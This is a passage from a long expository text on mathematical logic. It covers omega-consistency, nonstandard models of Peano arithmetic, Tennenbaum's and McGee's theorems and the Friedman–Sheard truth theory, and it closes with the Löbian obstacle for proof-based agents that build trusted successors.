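| n-consistent | Σn and Π(n+1) | Π(n+1) | PA + "PA proves a false Σn claim" |
| Omega-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 | Π3 | PA + "PA is omega-inconsistent" |
| Sound | all | no arithmetical formula | PA |

### Why no formula expresses soundness

To state "T is sound" in arithmetic, we would need a formula that defines truth. Each level of the arithmetical hierarchy has such a formula. Provability in Robinson arithmetic defines truth for Σ1 sentences, and each further level takes one more quantifier. But Tarski's theorem shows that no single formula defines truth for all levels.

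Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. By the diagonal lemma, there would be a sentence L equivalent to "not True(the code of L)". Then L would be true exactly when True did not hold of its code, which is to say exactly when L was not true. This contradiction is the liar paradox, and it shows that no such formula exists.

PA + φ is sound exactly when φ is true, so a formula that defines soundness would yield a formula that defines truth.

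Kreisel's argument also shows that no stronger condition guarantees soundness if an arithmetical formula can express it and every sound theory meets it. Let C be such a condition, and let K′ be a sentence equivalent to "PA + K′ does not meet C". If K′ were true, PA + K′ would be sound and would meet C, which would make K′ false. So K′ is false, and PA + K′ is an unsound theory that meets C. If C were soundness itself, K′ would be a liar sentence, which is why Salehi compares Kreisel's proof with Tarski's.

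There are two ways to get closer to full soundness. One is to add a single sentence stating that every theorem of T is true. Łełyk and Walsh note that this requires a new truth predicate, and that some theories with such a predicate are themselves omega-inconsistent. The other needs no new predicate and uses an infinite list of axioms, "if T proves φ, then φ" for each φ.

### Omega-consistency and models

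A theory is consistent exactly when it has a model, and sound exactly when the standard model is one of its models. Salehi shows that no class of models characterizes omega-consistency in this way. The proof uses a result of Daniel Isaacson.

**Isaacson's theorem.** If an omega-consistent theory that extends PA proves or refutes every arithmetical sentence, its theorems are exactly the true sentences.

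The proof goes up the hierarchy one level at a time. Suppose the theory proves all truths up to some level, and let "every number has P" be a truth at the next level. The theory proves "0 has P", "1 has P" and so on, so refuting the general statement would make it omega-inconsistent. Since it settles every sentence, it proves the statement. It also proves each true existential claim at the next level, because it proves a true instance of the claim.

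The sentences true in any given model of PA + K form a complete theory that contains the false sentence K, so by Isaacson's theorem that theory is omega-inconsistent. Every model of PA + K therefore has a formula φ that some element satisfies but no ordinary number does. PA + K is still omega-consistent because no single φ has this property in all of its models.

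## Nonstandard numbers and nonstandard times

In every model of S (PA plus "PA is inconsistent"), the first alarm comes at an element larger than every ordinary number. Such an element is called a nonstandard number, and a model that contains one is called a nonstandard model. PA also has nonstandard models, even though all its theorems are true. Thoralf Skolem constructed the first one in 1934, and logicians have since found a much shorter proof that such models exist.

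### Building a nonstandard model

The short proof uses a consequence of Gödel's completeness theorem.

**Compactness theorem.** If every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, then the whole set has a model.

Suppose the whole set had no model. By the completeness theorem, it would be inconsistent, so there would be a derivation of a contradiction from it. A derivation is finite and uses only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences would form a finite subset with no model.

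The construction, as van Oosten (1999) gives it in *Introduction to Peano Arithmetic*, goes as follows.

1. Add a new symbol c to the language of PA, as a name for some number.
2. Add to PA the infinitely many axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on.
3. Take any finite part of this enlarged theory. It mentions only finitely many of the new axioms, so there is a largest number n that it excludes. Let c stand for n + 1 in the standard model. Every sentence in the finite part is then true.
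4. Every finite part therefore has a model, and by the compactness theorem the whole theory has a model M.

M satisfies all the axioms of PA. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, as well as the element that c names, which is none of these. We can now drop the symbol c, since M is a model of PA whether or not one of its elements has a name.

The standard model satisfies each finite part for a suitable choice of c, but no single choice works for every part. The compactness theorem implies that another structure has a single c that works for all of them.

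### The order of a nonstandard model

For each ordinary n, PA proves that every number other than 0, 1, …, n is larger than n. So c is larger than every ordinary number. It must also have all the other properties that PA proves of every number. It is even or odd, it has a next number c + 1, and since it is not zero, it comes next after some number c − 1. That number is nonstandard too, because the number after an ordinary one is ordinary. Continuing in both directions gives a chain

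…, c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, …

with the same order as the integers, negative ones included. There is no smallest nonstandard number, because each one has another just below it.

In the dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, agent foundations researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why one chain is not enough. The number c + c is larger than c + n for every ordinary n, so it belongs to a later chain. Half of c, rounded down if c is odd, belongs to an earlier one. So there is no first or last chain. There is also a chain between any two others, because if a and b lie on different chains, then half of a + b, rounded down if necessary, lies on a chain between them.

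A model is countable if we can list its elements in a sequence. Every countable, densely ordered collection with no first or last member has the same order as the rational numbers. Therefore every countable nonstandard model of PA consists of the ordinary numbers followed by a copy of the rational numbers in which a copy of the integers replaces each rational.

These models all have the same order, but they differ in their addition and multiplication. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Reid, 2013) describes a way to produce as many of them as there are real numbers. The method starts with PA and adds either its Rosser sentence or the negation of that sentence. Either choice gives a consistent theory with its own Rosser sentence, so the choice can be repeated forever. Any two different infinite sequences of choices disagree about some sentence, so no model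 satisfies both.

Some nonstandard numbers are divisible by every positive ordinary number, a property that no ordinary number except zero has. PA proves that for every x there is a positive y divisible by each of 1, 2, …, x. Since c is larger than every ordinary number, taking x = c gives a y that every positive ordinary number divides. Then y + 1 has no ordinary prime factor. PA also proves that every number above 1 has a prime factor, so y + 1 has a nonstandard one.

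### Why no formula picks out the ordinary numbers

No formula of arithmetic can separate the ordinary numbers in M from the rest, though the division is obvious from outside M. Suppose a formula φ held in M of exactly the ordinary numbers. Then φ would hold of 0, and it would hold of x′ whenever it held of x. Induction for φ is an axiom of PA and so holds in M, which means φ would hold of every element of M. But φ does not hold of c, so no such formula exists.

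This implies a result that logicians call **overspill**. If a formula φ holds in M of every ordinary number, it also holds of some nonstandard number. Otherwise φ would pick out exactly the ordinary numbers, which no formula can do. Applying the same result to the formula "every number up to x has φ" shows that φ holds of every number up to some nonstandard one.

For example, suppose a number a in M is larger than nⁿ for every ordinary n. By overspill, a is also larger than dᵈ for some nonstandard d. Similarly, in any nonstandard model, if the house alarm is silent at every ordinary minute, then it is silent at every minute up to some nonstandard minute.

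### A proof of 0 = 1 with a nonstandard code

Let M be a model of S. Some element p of M satisfies the formula for "p codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA refutes this formula for each ordinary number, so p is nonstandard.

In M, p meets every condition the formula sets for a proof. It codes a sequence of lines with a first line and a last line, and the last line is 0 = 1. Each line either satisfies the formula that defines the axioms of PA or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic.

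However, p does not code a finite sequence of real sentences, because then it would be an ordinary number. At least one "axiom" that p uses has a nonstandard code. Otherwise, the largest code among its axioms would be an ordinary number k, and p would derive 0 = 1 from the finite list of axioms with codes up to k. By Mostowski's theorem, PA proves that this list is consistent, so no element of M codes such a derivation. The "axiom" with a nonstandard code must be an induction axiom, because PA has only finitely many others, all with ordinary codes. It applies induction to a "formula" that nobody could write down, so it corresponds to no real axiom of PA.

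The sentence 0 = 1 is false in M too, even though p "proves" it there. If a real proof ended in a falsehood, we could trace the error back to a false axiom in finitely many steps, because a false line that isn't an axiom must depend on an earlier false line. In p, this search could pass through lines with smaller and smaller nonstandard positions and never end. It could also reach a line that isn't a real sentence and so is neither true nor false in M. No formula defines truth for all sentences, so we cannot use induction in PA along the lines of p to show that they are all true.

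### A program that halts at a nonstandard step

We can code a program's finite run as a number, just as we can code a proof. At each step, the program has a configuration, which consists of its current instruction and the contents of its memory. A number can code each configuration, and a single number can code a finite sequence of them. "The program halts" then becomes the Σ1 claim that some number codes a sequence that starts with the initial configuration, follows the program's instructions at each step, and ends in a halting configuration.

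The alarm's search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA can be run as a program that halts if it finds one. In reality, the program never halts. But "this program halts" is a theorem of S, so it holds in M, where some element codes a complete run that ends when the program finds a nonstandard "proof" such as p. At every ordinary step, this run is identical to the real one, because PA can calculate the real configuration at that step. At later steps, the program tests nonstandard numbers. The change does not happen at any particular step, because there is no last ordinary step and no first nonstandard one.

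A **nonstandard time** is a time step whose index is a nonstandard number. No real process reaches one, because a clock that starts at 0 and advances one step at a time shows only ordinary numbers, however long it runs. When a model contains a halt at a nonstandard time, an element of the model satisfies the formula for a complete run. This does not mean that a machine would stop if we waited long enough.

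A program halts at a nonstandard step in some model of PA if and only if it never really halts and PA does not prove that it never halts. If both conditions hold, the completeness theorem gives a model in which the program halts, and the step must be nonstandard because PA rules out each ordinary one. Conversely, a program that really halts at step 97 halts at step 97 in every model. If PA proves that a program never halts, as it does for one that only repeats a single instruction, the program doesn't halt in any model.

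### Which theories have nonstandard models

The construction with the symbol c only required the axioms of PA to be true in the standard model, so it works for any sound theory, including the theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic. That theory has a nonstandard model M′ that satisfies exactly the same arithmetical sentences as the standard model. M′ contains nonstandard times, but a program that never halts in reality doesn't halt at any of them. For example, the search for a proof of 0 = 1 never finds one in M′, even at a nonstandard time.

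A nonstandard model alone is therefore no sign that anything is wrong with a theory. For a theory in the language of arithmetic, the difference between soundness and unsoundness is this:

- A sound theory has nonstandard models, and the standard model is also one of its models.
- A consistent but unsound theory has only nonstandard models.

Suppose a sound theory extending PA proves "the alarm eventually sounds". This claim holds in the standard model, so the alarm sounds at some ordinary minute n. PA proves that it sounds at minute n, so the alarm sounds then in every model of the theory, including the nonstandard ones. PA has models in which an alarm sounds only at a nonstandard time, but PA never proves that such an alarm sounds.

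S proves that the alarm sounds, but in each of its models the alarm sounds only at nonstandard times. An unsound theory need not make this kind of mistake. PA plus "PA is omega-inconsistent" is unsound, and all its models are nonstandard, but it is 1-consistent, so every Σ1 claim it proves has an ordinary witness. A theory that extends PA can prove that an event happens when it never does if and only if the theory is not 1-consistent. Agents whose promised action may come only at a nonstandard time raise this same problem.

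Goodstein's theorem is a Π2 claim that PA does not prove, so PA has a model in which some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. This sequence must start from a nonstandard number, because for each standard number PA proves that the sequence starting there reaches 0.

### More first-order axioms

It would be convenient to add axioms to PA that exclude all nonstandard times. First-order axioms can exclude some unwanted objects. Yudkowsky's dialogue describes a structure with three extra elements in a loop, where A is followed by B, B by C, and C by A, so each is three steps after itself. Induction proves that no number is three steps after itself, so no model of PA contains such a loop.

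A chain of nonstandard numbers is different, since no formula separates it from the ordinary numbers. The construction with c shows that no set of true first-order axioms can exclude such chains. Adding a new symbol meant to hold only of the ordinary numbers doesn't help. If the axioms for the symbol are true under its intended interpretation over the ordinary numbers, the compactness theorem again gives a model with an extra element.

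New axioms can still rule out particular events. In every model of PA + Con(PA), the search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA never succeeds, even at nonstandard times. But by Gödel's second theorem, every consistent, computably axiomatized theory T that extends PA, including PA + Con(PA), has models in which a search for a contradiction in T halts. We could exclude every false halt only by adding all the true Π1 claims, which no program can list.

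### The omega-rule

The omega-rule is an extra rule of inference that lets us infer "every number has φ" from the infinitely many premises "0 has φ", "1 has φ", "2 has φ" and so on, one for each ordinary number.

*The Completeness of PA with the ω-rule* (2011), a blog post, shows that PA with the omega-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic and no false one. The system proves nothing false because the omega-rule, like the ordinary rules, preserves truth about the ordinary numbers. The proof that it settles every sentence is by induction on complexity, like the proof of Isaacson's theorem. Suppose the system settles each instance of "every number has φ". If it proves them all, the omega-rule gives the general sentence, and if it refutes one, it refutes the general sentence too.

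The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Omega-completeness* notes that if an extension of PA proves a general statement whenever it proves all of the statement's instances, then it can prove every true sentence. It adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem established that ordinary formal arithmetic lacks this property.

Adding the omega-rule to S makes it inconsistent. For each ordinary number n, S proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so by the omega-rule no number codes one, which contradicts the new axiom. Every unsound theory that extends PA becomes inconsistent in the same way, because PA with the omega-rule refutes each of the theory's false theorems.

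The omega-rule excludes all false halts, but it does not exclude nonstandard numbers, because its theorems are the true sentences of arithmetic, which all hold in M′. A more serious problem for a reasoner is that a proof by the omega-rule may have infinitely many lines. Using the rule on the alarm would require a separate proof for every minute, and no program could finish checking them all. If a program produced these proofs, we would still need to know that it never fails, which is another claim about every number.

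A related approach allows infinitely long sentences instead of infinitely long proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitary Logic* gives the standard model as an example of a structure that such a language can characterize but a first-order language cannot. The key sentence is "every number is 0, or 1, or 2, or …", with one clause for each ordinary number. This excludes nonstandard numbers, but nobody can write it out in full.

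### Second-order logic

Second-order logic keeps both sentences and proofs finite. It adds variables for sets of numbers, so induction becomes a single axiom instead of a template:

For every set X, if 0 is in X, and x′ is in X whenever x is, then every number is in X.

In a nonstandard model, let X be the set of ordinary numbers. X contains 0 and the next number after each of its members, but it does not contain c, so the model violates the second-order induction axiom. That axiom applies to every set of numbers, while first-order induction applies only to sets that a formula defines, and no formula defines X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), this axiom and the basic axioms about "the next number" characterize the natural numbers up to isomorphism, which means that any two models have the same structure, though their objects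 may differ.

However, no proof procedure can derive everything that follows from the second-order axioms. A short argument for this, on the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers, uses the same premises as the construction of M. It adds to second-order arithmetic the statements that R is a number, that R is not 0, that R is not 1, and so on. Together these premises have no model, so every sentence follows from them, including 0 = 1. But a proof can use only finitely many premises, and any finite set of these has a model, so a system that never leads from truths to falsehoods cannot derive 0 = 1.

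The second-order axioms have only one model, so every true sentence of arithmetic follows from them. By Gödel's theorem, no program can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so no program can list exactly what follows from these axioms.

We can still reason in second-order logic with a computable set of rules, as mathematicians do. Leon Henkin proved a completeness theorem for such rules, but it covers a wider class of structures called general models. In a general model, "every set" refers only to the sets in some chosen collection. The collection may leave out the set of ordinary numbers, and then the induction axiom can hold even in a model that contains nonstandard numbers. So second-order logic gives stronger axioms to an agent that reasons by checkable proofs, but its proofs alone still can't exclude nonstandard times, just as proofs in PA can't.

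Logicians also disagree about whether the phrase "every set" has a definite meaning that second-order logic can rely on. The usual explanation comes from set theory, which is itself a first-order theory. In a model of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", the "natural numbers" include a nonstandard element that codes a contradiction in ZFC. Within this model, the second-order axioms of arithmetic have exactly one model up to isomorphism, as usual, but that model is nonstandard. Yudkowsky's dialogue defends second-order statements on the grounds that we can prove or refute some of them in finite time, so we may as well accept that the others are meaningful too, though it acknowledges that some mathematicians are uneasy about this step.

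### Tennenbaum's theorem

We might also exclude nonstandard models by requiring the model to be computable. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) calls a model computable if we can code its elements as ordinary numbers so that computable functions on the codes give the sums and products. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that only the standard model is computable.

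**Tennenbaum's theorem.** No countable nonstandard model of PA is computable.

The proof combines overspill with a fact about programs.

1. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. No program can always give an answer, answering "yes" for every program that halts with output 0 and "no" for every program that halts with output 1. If one did, we could write a program that asks it about that new program's own number and then outputs 1 after "yes" and 0 after "no". The answer would be wrong.
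2. For each ordinary k, we can find a number y that records the results of the first k programs after k steps. The prime number with index i divides y if program i has halted with output 0, and does not divide y if program i has halted with output 1. By overspill, a nonstandard model contains a y that does this for some nonstandard k. Any program that really halts does so after an ordinary number of steps, which is fewer than k, so y records its result correctly.
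3. Suppose a program could compute addition in this model. To find out whether a prime q with an ordinary index divides y, it could search for an element z and a remainder r below q such that q copies of z plus r equal y. PA proves that division with remainder is always possible, so the search would succeed. The program could then answer the questions in step 1, which is impossible.

A similar argument applies to multiplication. So nobody could find out what happens at nonstandard times by simulating a nonstandard model. For example, arithmetical formulas define addition in the model of S from Feferman's theorem, but no program computes that addition.

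Tennenbaum's theorem gives a reason to regard the standard model as special, but it does not provide an axiom that excludes nonstandard models. "Computable" means that a program finishes after a finite number of steps, and "finite" already means a standard number. Someone who did not know which numbers were standard could not use the theorem to find out.

The theorem also depends on addition and multiplication being the basic operations. *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* (Pakhomov 2022) describes a theory that has the same content as PA in a different vocabulary. Each theory can define the other's basic terms, and once we add the definitions, they prove the same theorems. Pakhomov's theory is about finite sets, which PA can represent as numbers, and its only basic relation, R, holds between three objects. A set x is a member of a set y exactly when R(x, y, z) holds for every z.

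Pakhomov proves that this version of PA has a nonstandard model in which a program can decide R. Tennenbaum's theorem still holds, because a program that computes R cannot in general tell whether x is a member of y without checking infinitely many z. The result covers every consistent theory that adds a computable list of axioms to a certain base theory for R, so it also applies to the counterpart of S. A theory that wrongly proves that some program halts can therefore have a computable model when it is written in terms of R. Pakhomov also shows that no theory equivalent in this sense to the set of all true sentences of arithmetic has a computable nonstandard model, whatever its basic terms are.

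## Truth theories that are consistent but omega-inconsistent

The omega-inconsistent theories described so far all contain a deliberately added false axiom. Axioms that look reasonable can also make a theory omega-inconsistent, and the clearest example comes from theories of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth, so to reason about it, logicians add a new symbol T to the language of PA, read T(x) as "x codes a true sentence", and write axioms for it.

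The obvious axioms for truth are "φ is true if and only if φ", one for each sentence φ. If φ may contain the word "true", a liar sentence λ, provably equivalent to "λ is not true", leads to the same contradiction as in the proof of Tarski's theorem. Tarski avoided the contradiction by applying "true" only to sentences that do not contain the word. Ordinary speakers do not follow this restriction, since anyone who accepts that "2 + 2 = 4" is true will also accept that "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" is true. A theory in classical logic that applies "true" to sentences containing the word has to weaken the obvious axioms.

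### The Friedman–Sheard theory

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard studied one such theory in 1987. Halbach (1994), in *A System of Complete and Consistent Truth*, gave it the form that logicians now use and proved the two versions equivalent. The theory, FS for short, consists of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain T, and these axioms:

- An equation is true exactly when its two sides have the same value.
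- The negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not true.
- A conjunction is true exactly when both of its parts are true, and a conditional is true exactly when its second part is true or its first part is not.
- "Every number has φ" is true exactly when, for every number x, "x has φ" is true.

These axioms apply even to sentences that contain T. FS also has two rules of inference, which let us infer "φ is true" from φ, and φ from "φ is true". The rules apply only to theorems, not to assumptions, so FS does not in general prove the conditional "if φ, then φ is true".

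This restriction blocks the liar paradox. If FS proved λ, the first rule would give "λ is true", but λ is equivalent to "λ is not true", so FS would be inconsistent. If FS proved not-λ, it would prove "λ is true" from the equivalence and "not-λ is true" from the rule, which together contradict the axiom for negation. So if FS is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes λ.

For sentences without T, the axioms yield every equivalence "φ is true if and only if φ". They also make FS stronger than PA. FS proves that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth. Since induction in FS covers formulas with T, FS can then prove that every theorem of PA is true. It also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, so it proves Con(PA).

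### McGee's theorem

Two years before Friedman and Sheard's paper, Vann McGee published a result about a family of such theories in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985).

**McGee's theorem.** Let Γ be a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and allows the inference from φ to "φ is true". Suppose that Γ also proves the following for all sentences and formulas:

- (Consistency) If not-φ is true, then φ is not true.
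- (Conditionals) If φ and "if φ, then ψ" are true, then ψ is true.
- (Generalization) If "x has φ" is true for every number x, then "every number has φ" is true.

Then Γ is omega-inconsistent.

FS meets all these conditions. The proof below follows the version in Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*.

For any sentence φ, let φ₀ be φ, φ₁ be "φ is true", φ₂ be "'φ is true' is true", and so on. A program can compute the code of φₙ from n and the code of φ, so a single formula can express "φₓ is true for every number x". A sentence φ is omega-true when this holds. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ that Γ proves equivalent to "γ is not omega-true".

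The proof first needs the fact that if φ is omega-true, then the sentence "φ is omega-true" is true. Suppose φₓ is true for every x. Then φₓ₊₁, which is the sentence "φₓ is true", is also true for every x. By Generalization, "φₓ is true for every number x" is true. The rest of the proof takes place in Γ.

1. Γ proves "if γ, then γ is not omega-true". The rule makes this conditional true, so by Conditionals, if γ is true, then "γ is not omega-true" is true.
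2. By Consistency, if γ is true, then "γ is omega-true" is not true.
3. By the preliminary fact, if γ is true, then γ is not omega-true.
4. If γ were omega-true, then γ₀, which is γ, would be true, and by step 3 γ would not be omega-true. So γ is not omega-true.
5. Γ has now proved the right-hand side of the equivalence for γ, so it proves γ.
6. Applying the rule to γ repeatedly gives "γ₀ is true", "γ₁ is true", "γ₂ is true" and so on.

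Γ is omega-inconsistent because it proves that "γₓ is not true" holds for some number x (step 4) but refutes it for each ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on (step 6).

Stern shows that the theorem is related to Gödel's second theorem. Löb's proof works for any notion that satisfies the three facts (a), (b) and (c) about provability, and with the omega-rule, omega-truth satisfies them too. For example, if a theory proves φ, the rule for truth gives "φₙ is true" for each n, and the omega-rule combines these into "φ is omega-true". So Löb's theorem holds for omega-truth. But Γ proves that 0 = 1 is not true, and therefore not omega-true, so it also proves "if 0 = 1 is omega-true, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem then yields 0 = 1, so Γ is inconsistent with the omega-rule, though it can be consistent without it.

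### Halbach's models

Halbach proved that FS is consistent by adapting the revision theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* illustrates the idea with a few sentences about one another's truth. The procedure starts with a guess about which of them are true, uses that guess to evaluate them all, and then repeats with the result as the new guess.

For FS, start with the ordinary numbers and any set H₀ of sentences. If T means "belongs to H₀", every sentence is either true or false. Let H₁ be the set of sentences that are true on this reading. Then let T mean "belongs to H₁", collect the sentences that are now true in H₂, and continue. At stage k, the numbers are the ordinary ones and T means "belongs to Hₖ". Every theorem of FS holds at all stages from some point on, for these reasons:

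- The axioms of PA hold at every stage, because the numbers are the ordinary ones.
- The truth axioms hold from stage 1 on. Each of these sets contains exactly the sentences that held at the stage before, and a negation holds exactly when the sentence negated does not. The other axioms hold for similar reasons.
- If φ holds at every stage from k on, then φ belongs to Hₖ₊₁ and all later sets, so "φ is true" holds from stage k + 1 on.
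- If "φ is true" holds at every stage from k + 1 on, then φ belongs to Hₖ₊₁ and all later sets, so φ holds from stage k on.

A proof uses the two rules only finitely many times, so its last line holds at all sufficiently late stages. No contradiction holds at any stage, so FS is consistent.

The same argument shows that FS is arithmetically sound, meaning that all its purely arithmetical theorems are true. A sentence without T has its ordinary truth value at every stage. If FS proves such a sentence, the sentence holds at some stage and is therefore true. So, unlike S, FS never proves that a program halts when the program runs for ever.

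### How a sound theory can be omega-inconsistent

A sound theory in the language of arithmetic is omega-consistent, but FS adds a truth predicate to that language, and its omega-inconsistency involves that predicate. To see how, suppose H₀ is empty. At stage 0, γ₀ is not true, so γ holds and is in H₁. The sentence γ₁, "γ is true", fails at stage 0, so it is not in H₁. At stage 1, γ₁ is therefore not true, and γ holds again. H₂ then contains γ₀ and γ₁ but not γ₂. In general, Hₖ contains γ₀ through γₖ₋₁ but not γₖ.

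At every stage, then, γₓ is not true for some ordinary number x. This x increases by one at each stage, so each γₙ is true at all stages after n. Every theorem of FS has a finite proof and holds from some stage on. FS proves that some γₓ is not true, and it also proves, for each ordinary n, that γₙ is true, but these theorems do not all hold together at any single stage.

No set of sentences, used to interpret T, makes all the theorems of FS hold over the ordinary numbers, so every model of FS contains a nonstandard number d for which γ_d is not true. A model of FS can still satisfy exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Those sentences hold at every stage, so adding them to FS creates no contradiction, and by the completeness theorem, the combined theory has a model.

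### Whether a truth theory needs the standard numbers

Philosophers of truth disagree about whether this disqualifies FS. In *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, Leitgeb (2007) lists eight norms for a theory of truth, including that it should allow its standard interpretation. He argues that a sentence without an interpretation is only a string of signs, and that we intend "true" to apply to finite strings. A theory that excludes this interpretation cannot be about the objects it was designed for.

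For Leitgeb, however, all eight norms hold only "everything else being equal", and McGee's theorem shows that no theory can meet them all. Anyone who keeps classical logic and lets "true" apply to sentences that contain it has to give something else up:

- The Kripke–Feferman theory gives up the match between what it proves and what it proves to be true. It proves the liar sentence λ, and it also proves that λ is not true.
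- Theories based on supervaluation, another of Saul Kripke's constructions, give up the principle that the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts. "λ or not-λ" is true, but neither λ nor not-λ is.
- FS gives up the standard model.

Changing the logic does not always avoid omega-inconsistency. Barrio and Da Ré, in *Truth without Standard Models*, discuss a theory in Łukasiewicz's logic, where sentences have values from 0 to 1. If A and B have values a and b, then "if A, then B" has the value 1 − a + b, or 1 if that is larger than 1. The theory is consistent and keeps every axiom "φ is true if and only if φ". Let D₀ be "if D, then 0 = 1", let Dₙ₊₁ be "if D, then Dₙ", and let D be equivalent to "some Dₓ is true". If D has the value d, then Dₙ has the value (n + 1)(1 − d), up to a maximum of 1. If d were below 1, some Dₙ would have the value 1, and so would D, which is a contradiction.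 So d is 1, and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on all have the value 0. Only a nonstandard number x can therefore make "some Dₓ is true" hold. Hartry Field's theory also changes the logic and keeps all the axioms, but it has a standard model.

The case for FS starts from the purpose of a truth predicate. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *The Deflationist's Axioms for Truth*, regard it as a logical tool for stating and proving generalizations, such as "every theorem of PA is true". They want a theory of truth to be simple, to make the truth of a sentence depend on its parts, to prove many generalizations, and to use the same logic, preferably classical, in its own proofs and for the sentences it proves true. FS does well on all of these criteria, while they write that the Kripke–Feferman theory "scores miserably" on the last.

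Barrio and Da Ré quote several writers who consider omega-inconsistency tolerable. Sheard wrote in 2001 that it "does not present a significant impediment to the effective use of those theories". Leon Horsten's reason was that the arithmetical theorems of FS are true. He and Halbach added that omega-inconsistency causes problems only for self-referential sentences about truth, where our intuitions are unreliable anyway.

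In *Truth as a logical connective*, Yatabe (2015) offers a bolder defence, tracing omega-inconsistency to a valuable feature of the truth predicate, its power to express infinitely long claims in a finite sentence. When we unfold γ, we get "it is not true that it is true that it is true …" without end. Computer scientists routinely handle such objects, called coinductive, as endless streams from which a program can always take the next item. Yatabe compares γ to a rumour that Taro heard from Jiro, who heard it from Saburo, where we can check each step but cannot in practice trace the rumour to its source. His defence covers only part of FS, because to treat truth as a logical connective he keeps the two rules but gives up the axioms by which truth commutes with the connectives and quantifiers.

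Barrio and Da Ré answer that endless unfolding is not enough to cause omega-inconsistency. Let A be a sentence equivalent to "A is omega-true", like γ but without the negation. A unfolds forever, but we can interpret it over the ordinary numbers by letting every Aₙ be true. The Kripke–Feferman theory also allows endless unfolding and has a standard model. This reply works against the claim that a truth predicate with enough expressive power must exclude the standard numbers. It leaves open whether FS is worth adopting despite its drawbacks.

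Their main objections to FS itself concern what T applies to. In every model of FS, γ_d is not true for some nonstandard d, so by the axiom for negation, the negation of γ_d is true. But γ_d has a nonstandard number of "it is true that" prefixes, so it corresponds to no sentence anybody could write. T therefore always applies to something that is not a sentence. All nonstandard models of PA contain such extra "sentences", but PA also has a model without them. Barrio (2010), in *Theories of Truth without Standard Models and Yablo's Sequences*, points out that the problem is worse in second-order logic. The second-order axioms of arithmetic have only the standard model, so adding a truth theory that excludes it leaves no model.

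FS also refutes a natural statement of its own correctness, "every theorem of FS is true". FS proves γ, and it proves by induction on n that every γₙ is a theorem of FS, because the rule for truth derives each from the one before. If every theorem were true, every γₙ would be true, which FS refutes. So FS proves that some theorem of FS is not true, although for each theorem φ it proves that φ is true.

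Barrio and Da Ré conclude that a supporter of FS has to regard the theory as unsound. FS proves "not every theorem of FS is true", so either FS has an untrue theorem or this statement is itself a false theorem. Halbach and Horsten's reply about self-reference is weaker here, because the statement is a plain generalization about theorems, the kind they want a truth predicate for. However, the statement is correct at each of Halbach's stages, since γₖ is a theorem that does not belong to Hₖ. It becomes false only if T has to apply to everything that FS proves, and T does not do so at any stage.

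Halbach's proof is enough for someone who uses T only to derive facts about numbers, but not for someone who wants FS to describe which sentences are true, because no set of sentences fits the description. *Revision Revisited* (Horsten, Leigh, Leitgeb and colleagues, 2012) calls FS "ultimately not very attractive" because nobody can add reflection principles to it in a natural way. Reflection principles are axioms stating that what a theory proves is true, and logicians also use them to let one theory derive a sentence from the fact that another theory proves it. PA plus "every theorem of PA is true" is sound, whereas FS plus "every theorem of FS is true" is inconsistent.

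## Chains of theories in which each trusts the next

An agent that acts only on proofs needs a reflection principle when it builds another agent of the same kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A property "tiles" when agents maintain it over time, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the habit of acting only on proofs to tile, so that an agent could approve a successor with this habit, the successor could approve another, and so on without end.

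### Acting on a successor's proofs

Suppose an agent's goal G is that the water pipes in a house do not freeze tonight. The agent reasons in a theory T that extends PA and can describe the heating and the weather. It takes an action b only if it has a proof in T of b → G, which says that if someone takes b, the pipes do not freeze.

The agent has to hand over before the evening forecast arrives. It considers building a successor that will read the forecast and choose a heating setting. The successor reasons in a theory T′ and follows the same rule, so it chooses setting b only if it has a proof in T′ of b → G. The first agent may build the successor only if it can prove in T that doing so achieves G. The proof would go like this:

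1. The successor will choose some setting b.
2. Its program allows it to choose b only after finding a proof in T′ of b → G. So T′ proves b → G.
3. Therefore b → G.
4. The successor chooses b, so G.

The agent wrote the successor's program, so it can prove steps 1 and 2 by studying that program. Step 3 infers b → G from "T′ proves b → G", and nothing in the program justifies that inference. T needs extra axioms for this step, and the trust schema provides the axiom "if T′ proves φ, then φ" for each φ.

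The agent doesn't know which setting the successor will choose, so it needs the axiom for every possible b. Twenty axioms are enough for twenty settings, but if the successor's options are unlimited, the agent needs a schema with a variable: for every number x, if T′ proves φ(x), then φ(x). Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives the instance needed for tiling as "for every b, if T′ proves b → G, then b → G".

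The agent could avoid the schema by proving b → G itself for every setting and every possible forecast, but then it would have done all of its successor's reasoning in advance.

### Why a theory cannot trust itself

Löb's theorem rules out the simplest plan, which is to give the successor the same theory, so that T′ is T. T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that T already proves, so the agent can trust its copy's proof about a heating setting only if T already proves the same thing. If T proved every instance of this schema, it would prove 0 = 1. This is the "Löbian obstacle" in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's title.

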